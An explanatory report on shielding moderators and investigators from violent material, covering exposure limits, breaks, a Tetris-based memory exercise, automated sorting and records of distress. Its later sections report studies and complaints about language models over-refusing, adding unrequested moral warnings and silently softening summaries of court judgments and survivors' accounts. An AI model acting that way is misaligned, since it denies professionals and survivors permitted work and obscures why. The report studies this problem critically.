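Even with a good clinical description, a moderator will have to look at some videos herself. Her employer can limit how long she spends on them, give her time to recover, or use software to decide some cases before they reach her. Unions and safety bodies recommend time limits, but none of these is based on a trial. The best evidence concerns what people do after exposure, and it comes from hospital staff, patients and volunteers, none of whom viewed violent material for a living. Automated sorting reduces how many items a person sees, but those left are often the hardest.

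### One hour a day

The most specific limit comes from *The People Behind the Screens*, published in June 2025 by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. It proposes limiting moderators to one hour of egregious content a day and five hours a week, and rotating them to milder work in between. The weekly limit would matter only to moderators who work more than five days a week. Moderators could ask to leave a queue they found traumatic without penalty, and nobody would have a quota for the worst material.

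The international moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed spent about three hours a day on distressing material. If all of that counted as egregious, an employer with the same volume of work would need three times as many moderators to stay within the limit.

The union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. The results are useful evidence about working conditions, but they don't compare one hour with two. The union also argues that its limit mirrors good practice in the emergency services. Its examples support rotating staff, but none includes a number of hours. Some Canadian police departments move staff out of homicide or child abuse units after a set time. Emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany have no productivity targets when they return to work after a critical incident. Editors at some news organisations can reassign journalists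 who cover war crimes.

Other recommendations are vaguer. OSHwiki advises employers to cap hours, alternate disturbing and neutral tasks, and require breaks away from the screen. Gauthier and colleagues also favour daily limits, although their data showed no clear link between hours and symptoms. Mihalache and Szostak give figures for breaks, but these come from research on other kinds of work.

| Rule | Figure | What it rests on |
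|---|---|---|
| Cap on egregious content (UNI Global Union) | 1 hour a day, 5 a week | Judgement, informed by a survey and interviews |
| Caps, rotation and mandatory breaks (OSHwiki) | None | Judgement, informed by correlations between exposure and distress |
| Daily exposure limits (Gauthier and colleagues) | None | Judgement |
| Rotation out of some Canadian police units | "A set time" | Custom; the union cites no trial |
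| Breaks (Mihalache and Szostak) | 20 minutes or more after taxing work, shorter and more frequent ones for repetitive work | Research on other jobs |

A time limit can be sensible without a trial behind it, but how it spreads the hours may matter as much as the total. Spence and DeMarco found that distress jumped with daily exposure. Five hours spread over five days would be daily exposure, while the same five hours on a single day would be weekly exposure but would break the union's daily limit. If an employer tripled its staff to keep everyone under an hour a day, three times as many people would see violence daily. A large employer could test which pattern is better by randomly assigning teams to each and comparing their symptoms after six months.

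### Breaks, with and without kittens

In an experiment reported in *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) asked 387 people on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom had moderated content before, to judge abusive text posts. Everyone could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the break, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", a second also saw pictures of baby animals, and a third saw landscapes.

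The pictures seem to have backfired for moderators with more than two years' experience. Those who saw them ended up more tired and more distressed than those who had a plain break. The gap in distress was 0.64 standard deviations for animal pictures and 0.77 for landscapes. Newer moderators showed no detectable difference. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, or interrupted their rest.

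Because of a survey error, participants picked one of three links themselves, so the allocation wasn't truly random. The researchers also didn't measure distress beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. The experiment can't show whether breaks help, because everyone was offered them. It is still a reason for an assistant to leave a break empty unless the user wants something in it.

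Many moderators can't afford to pause. Some told UNI Global Union that productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay, and one in Tunisia described skipping meals and toilet breaks to meet the target. At about a minute per video, a moderator who takes a 20-minute break reviews about 20 fewer. Unless her employer lowers her target to match, she will fall behind if she follows a prompt to rest.

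### Tetris after a violent film

The most promising thing to do after exposure is an exercise built around the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling blocks to fit them together. Highfield, Iyadurai and Holmes (2025), in *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task*, describe how it works:

1. The person briefly calls to mind the worst moment of the event, without describing it at length.
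2. She plays for about 20 minutes, picturing how each block will look when turned before she places it.

Intrusive memories are mostly visual. In theory, recalling one makes it temporarily open to change, and playing Tetris then competes for the mental resources the image needs, so the brain stores the image again in a weaker form and it comes back less often. In the first hours after an event, the memory hasn't settled yet, so the game may interfere with how the brain first stores it. By this theory, playing Tetris without a reminder of the event isn't enough.

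In *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues (2026) tested the exercise on 99 British health-care workers who had at least three intrusive memories a week from traumatic events at work. One group had an hour's guided session online and could then repeat the exercise alone. A second group listened to Mozart instead, and a third continued with their usual care. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 in the Tetris group and 5 in each of the others. The benefit lasted six months, even though the staff still faced trauma at work.

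In *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma*, Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues (2026) pooled five trials with 359 people and found that the tasks reduced intrusive memories by about seven a week, with an uncertainty range of four to ten. They rate that evidence as moderately certain. The effect on overall PTSD symptoms was small and much less certain. Much of this research comes from the group that developed the method, and Allahim and colleagues want larger independent trials before anyone treats it as established.

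The reviewed trials included hospital staff, refugees, crash survivors and women who had had emergency caesareans, but no moderators or investigators. The closest match to a moderator's situation is a laboratory study. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma*, deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues (2025) showed 100 healthy volunteers 11.5 minutes of traumatic footage. An AI guide then explained the procedure by text chat, asked each person to summarise it and corrected any mistakes. Those who played a block game for 15 minutes reported 11.6 intrusive memories over the next week, compared with 21.0 among those who listened to a podcast about classical music.

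An assistant can evidently give the instructions. But both groups had the AI guide, so the study doesn't show whether it gives them as well as a person would. Three of the four researchers work for Ruby Neurotech, the company that developed the system.

Another film study, *Effects on intrusive memories of playing Tetris* (van Schie, Kessler and Engelhard, 2026), found no benefit. Ninety students watched a nine-minute scene of a man being beaten to death. A third of them recalled the worst moment and then played Tetris, a third played while holding the memory in mind, and a third sat quietly. The groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories over the following week, and the results were about five and a half times as likely if the exercise made no difference as if it did. However, the students played for only ten minutes, and there was little room for improvement because they averaged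 fewer than four intrusive memories in the week, compared with 16 for the volunteers in the AI-guided study.

The exercise would need adapting for moderators. Someone who saw 40 violent clips and played Tetris for 20 minutes after each would spend more than 13 hours playing. It makes more sense to offer the exercise at the end of a shift, or the next day, for the one image that keeps coming back. That is also closer to what the health-care workers did, since they listed their intrusive memories and worked on one at a time.

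An investigator might worry that playing Tetris will weaken a memory she needs for a report or a trial. *Testing a dose–response effect of the visuospatial game Tetris* (Broughill, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which players had fewer intrusive memories of a film but recognised it as well as the other participants did. That is reassuring, but recognising scenes from a film is easier than giving evidence about them under cross-examination.

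Talking through the clip may be worse than playing a game. UNI Global Union recommends compulsory debriefing after severe content. But Allahim and colleagues note that a single session of psychological debriefing soon after trauma may make some people worse, and Highfield and colleagues report that verbal tasks after a distressing film have sometimes increased intrusive memories. These concerns don't apply to ongoing counselling, and nobody should discourage a moderator who wants to talk, but an assistant shouldn't ask her to describe a killing as a routine part of her break.

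### What sorting removes and what it leaves

One way software can keep an item from reaching a person is known-file matching, which recognises material that someone has already judged. It converts each file into a short code, called a hash, and checks it against a list of hashes from known files. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Matching spares people from having to look again at known abuse images, but it can't recognise new ones.

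Software can also group duplicates in a queue. If 40 users post the same video of a stabbing, a moderator can judge the footage once. The moderator still has to judge each caption separately, because a caption alone can be grounds for removing a video.

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule. The operator picks two cut-off scores. The software removes everything above the higher one, leaves up everything below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Moving the scores closer together reduces reviewers' exposure, but more of the software's mistakes go unreviewed. Steiger and colleagues explain that platforms still need people because errors have serious consequences, many judgements are subjective, and the rules and the offending content keep changing.

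As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a queue of 600 flagged items, of which 150 are graphic.

| Step | Items settled | Items left | Graphic items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 600 | 150 |
| Known-file matching | 120 | 480 | 90 |
| Grouping duplicates | 80 | 400 | 80 |
| Classifier | 280 | 120 | 60 |

The classifier settles 70 per cent of the items that reach it, and the moderator sees 120 items instead of 600, a fall of 80 per cent. The number of graphic items falls by only 60 per cent, because in this example harmless posts are easier for the software to settle. The graphic share of her queue therefore rises from a quarter to a half.

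The remaining items are also likely to take longer. Mihalache and Szostak point out that automation leaves people with the ambiguous cases, such as footage that could be news or propaganda. If she averaged 30 seconds on each of the original 150 graphic items and needs 75 seconds on each of the remaining 60, she spends 75 minutes looking at violence with or without automated sorting.

Her employer might not reduce her target, either. If it filled her day with the items left over from five such queues, she would be back to 600 items, 300 of them graphic. She would see twice as much violence as before the software was introduced. To prevent this, the employer could limit her time with graphic material and let the number of items vary.

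Sorting has other drawbacks. If the classifier gets 2 per cent of its 280 decisions wrong, five or six mistakes go through unseen, and someone has to check a sample of its decisions to catch them. People also have to label the material that trains it. Some of the workers UNI Global Union interviewed said they had to remove the blur to label images precisely enough, so sparing moderators depends partly on exposing labellers to the material.

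Automated matching can pick out the abuse images that police have already graded, which saves a forensic examiner a lot of unnecessary viewing. She still has to look at the new images closely and soon, because they may show a child whom nobody has identified.

### What an assistant could count and reorder

An assistant can count only the violent items that a moderator opens through its own tool. Suppose she has it describe 12 clips, watches 80 more in the platform's own player and then reads appeals from users whose posts she removed. If the assistant told her she had seen 12 violent clips that day, she might conclude that she could safely take on more. It should report "12 in this tool", and it should count footage separately from written descriptions, since an hour of each may affect her differently.

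A count could also reveal an unfair rota. A moderator in Portugal told UNI Global Union that some workers handled three or four times as much content as others, partly because the evening shift had more posts and fewer people. Totals for each shift would show the employer that problem without identifying individual workers.

The assistant could also reorder the queue. Grouping similar items lets a moderator prepare for them and choose when to start, but it also creates long runs of similar distressing material. UNI Global Union heard of a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit material to one worker because that person was good at it. Software that routed items by past accuracy could easily do the same. Mixing in neutral items, as OSHwiki recommends, breaks up the runs but makes each violent clip more of a surprise. Without a trial comparing grouping with mixing, the assistant could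 let the moderator choose, as long as urgent items, such as a live threat of suicide, always come first.

Suggesting a break is the easiest of these measures to justify. The adjustable reminders that Mihalache and Szostak recommend could depend on the severity of the material as well as the time elapsed. An assistant could also offer the Tetris exercise to someone who mentions an image that keeps coming back, provided it explains that nobody has tested the exercise on moderators.

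### Records of exposure and records of distress

Any software that counts exposure creates a record, and how sensitive that record is depends on what it contains. An employer learns little from a list of the clips a moderator opened, since it assigned them. An estimate of how upset she was is much more sensitive. An assistant could guess this from slower decisions, shorter messages or a remark about sleeping badly, and a manager could use the guess to decide whose contract to renew.

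The system that deBettencourt and colleagues built tracked the size of people's pupils, which grew as the game got harder and helped to predict who would have fewer intrusive memories. Researchers can use this signal to check whether the exercise is working, but the monitoring could become intrusive if an employer used it to check how hard someone is concentrating at work.

Moderators already have reason to be wary of monitoring. One told UNI Global Union that the company therapist was "only there to assess if we're still fit to work". A moderator who suspects that the software is there for the same reason will stop mentioning her nightmares to it, and the monitoring will miss the people it was meant to find.

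Digital labour platforms should not use automated monitoring to process data on workers' "emotional or psychological state", according to the preamble to the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which OSHwiki quotes. The directive covers people who get their tasks through such platforms, so it wouldn't protect every moderator at an outsourcing firm.

OSHwiki also recommends regular checks with validated mental health questionnaires. The two positions are compatible if the worker knows she is answering a questionnaire and the results go to a clinician. OSHwiki recommends keeping confidential support explicitly separate from performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. An assistant should likewise keep anything a moderator tells it about her health out of reports to her manager, and it should not secretly guess at her mood.

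She should be able to keep a copy of the exposure record, because it could support a later claim for compensation. But the assistant has no good reason to store a log of the break reminders she dismissed, because it does little for her health and would help the company blame her.

### Who should be able to say stop

A hard stop is the riskiest thing an assistant could do on its own initiative. Like any refusal, it may lead the moderator to watch the next clip in full, and if the tool locks her out, the clip goes to a colleague. When ten moderators share 300 violent clips a day, a limit of 30 each just covers the work. If one of them is ill, 30 clips are left over, and either someone exceeds the limit or posts that should come down stay up.

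She could also lose money. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that their software let them switch off egregious content. When they did, they received few tasks or none, and the company treated them as inactive and didn't pay them for the time. Workers will mostly not use a protection if it loses them a day's wages, and making it mandatory would cut her pay.

An employer can deal with all of these problems. It can see her work across every tool, hire enough people to make a limit realistic, pay her for the hours she spends on other tasks and negotiate the limit with a union. The assistant can then enforce that limit by warning her at 25 clips and passing the thirty-first to someone who is still under the limit. OSHwiki recommends that employers also stop workers from bypassing safeguards to earn more or go faster. That is fair once employers have removed the financial reason to bypass them,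 but much harder to defend while half of someone's pay depends on speed.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can do none of this for its users. Suppose a human rights investigator is translating voice messages from people trapped in a besieged town, and in the forty-first they say where they are hiding. If her organisation sets a daily limit of 40, a colleague can take over. If the assistant's developer set the limit, there might be nobody to take over, and the message would wait until the next day. The assistant should tell her that she has been through 40 messages without a break, and then translate the next one.

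## Whether the assistant can tell who is asking and what the task needs

Before an assistant can suggest a break to a human rights investigator and then carry on translating, it has to identify her as an investigator. Usually its only evidence is her own statement. Guides to writing prompts advise users to state their role so that the model will, for example, give a lawyer an answer suited to a lawyer. With some models, however, stating a role makes a refusal more likely.

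### "I am legal counsel"

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, which a court could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. Each model received 1,000 English questions on subjects such as violence, sex and crime, all harmless but worded in ways that can look dangerous.

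The researchers asked each question on its own and then after each of three openings, whose wording appears in the first version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026). In one, the user is a defence lawyer who needs to understand something for a client. In another, adapted from prompts that a national supreme court uses, the user is "legal counsel working for a national supreme court on an official case". The third is a jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

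| Questions refused | No opening | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Gemma and Apertus refused a polite lawyer more often than someone openly trying to remove their restrictions.

Kucherenko and colleagues report that legal openings raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The upper end of that range comes from particular languages and topics. In the English totals, neither legal opening multiplied any model's refusals by more than about 2.6. The supreme-court opening raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4 to 25.1 per cent in French, an eighteenfold rise, but only from 1.9 to 3.5 per cent in German.

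The researchers also asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In English, Llama refused 18.8 per cent of the paragraphs without an opening and 69 per cent with the supreme-court one, so a clerk who mentioned her job would have got much less help. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing either way, so a court's choice of model matters more than how its clerks introduce themselves.

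Nobody has established why a job title has this effect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in cybersecurity and suggests two reasons. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so training may have made models more likely to refuse requests that include such claims. A justification may also mark the request as sensitive. The length of the opening alone probably isn't the cause, because the jailbreak was also a long opening and didn't raise Gemma's refusals. But the legal study can't rule length out, because it didn't test an equally long opening with no claim to authority, such as one from a gardener.

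### Whether larger models do the same

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five larger models on drafting translations and summaries, as clerks at the Swiss court do. They chose the 100 most severe passages they could find in the court's criminal judgments, most of them about sexual offences, and put each into four languages. They counted refusals and warnings added to completed work.

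| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are for unusually severe passages, so a clerk would meet fewer refusals in an ordinary week.

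One sentence telling the larger Llama that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals, whereas the supreme-court opening had raised the smaller Llama's. The difference may come from where the court was mentioned rather than from model size. It was mentioned in the larger model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes, but in the user's message to the smaller one. A user can type anything, so it makes sense for a model to give the operator's instructions more weight, as OpenAI's ranking of instructions does. The result comes from a single run of 500 requests, and Wuhrmann and colleagues want a larger test.

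Studies of other large models disagree. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition, using three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the students' authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may comply on a second try.

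In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models of up to 120 billion parameters 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models included safety advice about as often for a self-described physician or pharmacology researcher as for an anonymous user. Stating an identity did affect their answers to a separate set of medical questions, where any identity, including "patient", made answers about 45 per cent longer.

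In the widest comparison, *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology research requests in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. In a smaller test with five of the models, changing the system prompt moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. An explanation that gets one product to answer may therefore have no effect on another.

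These studies don't show how the newest commercial assistants treat a professional who states her role and asks for distressing material. An employer can find out by giving a candidate model the same passages with and without a job title. The employer should test in every language its staff work in, since the larger Llama refused 13.6 per cent of translations into French and 1.9 per cent into German. It should also repeat each request, because across the five models in the Swiss test, 19 per cent of requests drew a refusal or a warning at least once in three tries, but only 6 per cent did so every time.

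A model that accepted every claim to be a professional would have the opposite problem. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models with risky requests about eating disorders. A false claim of this kind made Qwen much more likely to comply, while Gemma still mostly refused. Someone with an eating disorder can easily claim to be a dietitian, and in that case the person asking is the one at risk.

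### Refusals that look like protection

Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of a judgment about child abuse, and the assistant replies that it can't summarise a passage of that kind. The assistant may be guarding against misuse, which would be over-refusal because the court already holds the judgment and a summary harms nobody. It may be sparing her the details, which is shielding. Or a separate filter may have reacted to the wording before the model processed the request. The clerk sees the same reply in all three cases. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raises a similar concern that refusals of political requests take many forms and may confuse users.

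When an assistant withholds material, the professional who asked for it needs to know why, because each reason calls for a different reply. If the assistant is shielding her from distress, her consent should be enough. If it is trying to prevent misuse, she has to show a legitimate purpose, and her willingness to be upset is irrelevant. If a filter has blocked the text, nothing she types will help, and she needs to contact whoever runs the tool. An assistant that withholds material for the user's sake should therefore tell her so and explain how to get the rest.

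The added warnings in the Swiss test are closer to shielding. In one example, Gemma summarised a passage but opened by calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse" and closed with a note on how disturbing the topic was. The clerk gets her summary along with an opinion on a case her court must judge impartially. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that staff can see such comments as an attempt to influence them.

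Silent softening is harder to detect than refusal. Wuhrmann and colleagues used three AI models as judges. The judges' ratings agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal but hardly better than chance on whether a translation had been softened, so the researchers left softening out of their main results. When they read some of the larger Llama's summaries themselves, they found that it sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence, which a buyer comparing refusal rates would miss.

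An operator's permission doesn't always solve the problem either. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, found that it had broken his software, which survivors of sexual violence used to write down what had happened to them and turn it into a structured report for police, lawyers or therapists. Google lets developers relax its safety filters, and Darcy's users could switch them off. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that even with every filter disabled, the model refused or produced "hollow boilerplate".

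Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, drawing on Darcy's interview with The Register, reports that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his tools, and that some users got stuck midway through intake interviews. A second app, for people with PTSD or a history of abuse, told its users that their experiences were too explicit to process. Google confirmed it knew of the complaint but didn't explain the cause.

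Whatever the cause, refusing to format these accounts couldn't have shielded the people who wrote them from their own memories. Other developers complained that Google had redirected requests for an older version of the model to the new one without notice, so software they had tested was now running on a different version. One person replied on the forum that Google offers preview models for testing, not for live services. That is a fair criticism of relying on a preview, but it doesn't explain why a permission setting had no effect.

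In *PROHIBITED_CONTENT on legal report*, a developer who was summarising and indexing public EU court decisions reports the same problem, with Gemini blocking some that dealt with abuse, violence or minors. The only reply suggests adjusting the safety settings, which had not worked for Darcy.

Complaints like these show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Commercial models answer most questions that are sensitive but routine. In *HealMed* (2026), four of them openly refused between 0 and 0.44 per cent of medical questions across nine languages. The complaints come from people who work on sexual violence and abuse, the subjects on which forensic examiners and prosecutors most need help.

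### What four jobs need to see

An assistant can often learn more about what someone needs from the request than from their job title. An investigator who asks which street a video shows doesn't need a description of the bodies in it, but she does need one if she asks whether the wounds match a witness's account. The assistant can answer both questions without knowing whom she works for.

| Job | What a tool can't hide | What it often can |
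|---|---|---|
| Grading child abuse images | The act, and the signs of the child's age | Files that police have already graded; sound |
| Verifying war footage | Landmarks, shadows, uniforms and weapons; wounds, if the claim concerns them | Faces of the dead, while she works out the place and time |
| Preparing a prosecution | The witness's exact words, the order of events, injuries that affect the charge | Photographs, while she searches for dates or duplicates |
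| Testing an AI model | The output, exactly as the model produced it | Near-copies of an output she has already recorded |

Shielding has the least room in police work that involves classifying child sexual abuse material. General-purpose assistants can't lawfully handle this material, so the question arises only for specialised police tools. Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023) interviewed seven analysts in one British police unit for *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*. Analysts put each new abuse file in one of three legal categories, according to the sexual activity it depicts. Blurring the part that upsets an analyst would usually hide what they need to see to choose the category.

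A video makes this harder, because a later scene can move it into a more serious category. An analyst can stop early only once she has seen something that puts it in the most serious category. Even then, a colleague whose task is to identify the child may need the rest. To find out where the abuse was filmed, he needs to see the furniture and the view from the window, but a tool could cover the people.

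Replacing pictures with words wouldn't reliably spare these analysts distress either. One told Strickland and colleagues that descriptions "can be a lot more real than actually looking at images", and found chat logs of grooming especially hard. Analysts got relief by switching to another kind of case, such as fraud. A manager can arrange that switch, but an assistant can't. Analysts may also hide their need for relief. One said colleagues were "frightened to voice" their difficulties in case they lost their jobs, so an assistant shouldn't treat silence as a sign that someone is coping.

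Someone verifying war footage can hide more of it, because the work comes in stages. She can keep the sound off and the bodies covered while she works out where and when a video was filmed, and that stage will expose many fakes. She may need the sound later to hear gunfire and accents. To check a claim that soldiers shot prisoners at close range, somebody eventually has to look at the wounds in full colour.

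A prosecutor's needs depend on the charge. Whether an attacker said "I'll kill you" before or after the first blow may bear on intent, so she needs to know the exact words and when they were said. She probably doesn't need the hospital photographs open while she builds a timeline, but they become essential if the defence disputes how serious the injuries were.

AI testers have to read the output unsoftened, but some of the strain comes earlier, from playing an abuser or a racist. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. The participants showed physical signs of stress even when they communicated with her only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. Shrinking pictures or muting voices might therefore help a tester, but it wouldn't remove the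 strain of composing the abuse. Pendse and colleagues suggest addressing that strain with practices borrowed from actors, such as debriefing and keeping a separate computer profile for the role.

When a request doesn't make clear what the user needs, the assistant can ask, "Do you need the injuries described, or only the place and time?" Today's models may not ask often enough. Sadi and colleagues removed an essential detail from factual questions, so that it was unclear, for example, which chief or team the user meant. Five models asked for clarification or declined only 34 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed. The researchers had instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions. An operator could instead instruct its assistant to ask when a request is unclear.

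### Weighing the two mistakes

An assistant that can't identify its users will sometimes withhold material from a professional who needs it and sometimes show it to a person who isn't ready for it. Which mistake matters more depends on who uses the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a description of a killing, and everyone who isn't a professional would be badly shaken by it. Each professional refused counts as one point, and so does each non-professional exposed.

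A third policy puts the description behind a one-line notice and a click. Suppose the click costs a professional a hundredth of a point, and the notice persuades one unprepared person in five to turn back. If *p* is the share of professionals, the average cost per request is:

- full delivery: 1 − *p*
- refusal: *p*
- one-click reveal: 0.01*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)

| Professionals among 1,000 users | Full delivery | Refusal | One-click reveal |
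|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 721 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 405 |
| 900 | 100 | 900 | 89 |
| 990 | 10 | 990 | 18 |

With these invented numbers, refusal is best when professionals make up less than about 45 per cent of users, requiring a click is best between about 45 and 95 per cent, and full delivery is best above that.

The first row's case for refusal in a general-purpose assistant, where few users are professionals, depends on the assumption that everyone else is unprepared. But most adults who ask about a killing in the news can cope with the answer. If only 90 of the 900 non-professionals would be badly shaken, and refusing the other 810 is also a mistake, then refusal gets 910 penalty points, full delivery 90 and the click about 81. For refusal to beat the click, exposing an unprepared person would have to be more than 12 times as bad as refusing someone who could cope. That might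 be true of weight-loss advice for a person with an eating disorder, but it is hard to believe of a description of a stabbing.

These calculations make refusal look better than it is because they leave out refused users who play the recording anyway and the victims and defendants who depend on a professional's work.

They may also overstate the benefit of making users click through a notice. If 90 in 1,000 users are unprepared, the notice has to turn back about one in ten of those 90 to outweigh the small nuisance to everyone else. Experiments on warnings suggest that it might not turn back that many, although a notice that describes the material has a better chance. If exposure is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, turning back one in a hundred of them is enough.

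Operators often know what share of their users are professionals, but assistants rarely do. In a review tool that only moderators can open, every user is a professional, so a click-through notice meant to protect strangers has no purpose, although a moderator may still want the material blurred. A general-purpose assistant can keep the notice short and remember the answer, so that an investigator with forty recordings to translate would click only once and wouldn't have to prove who she is.
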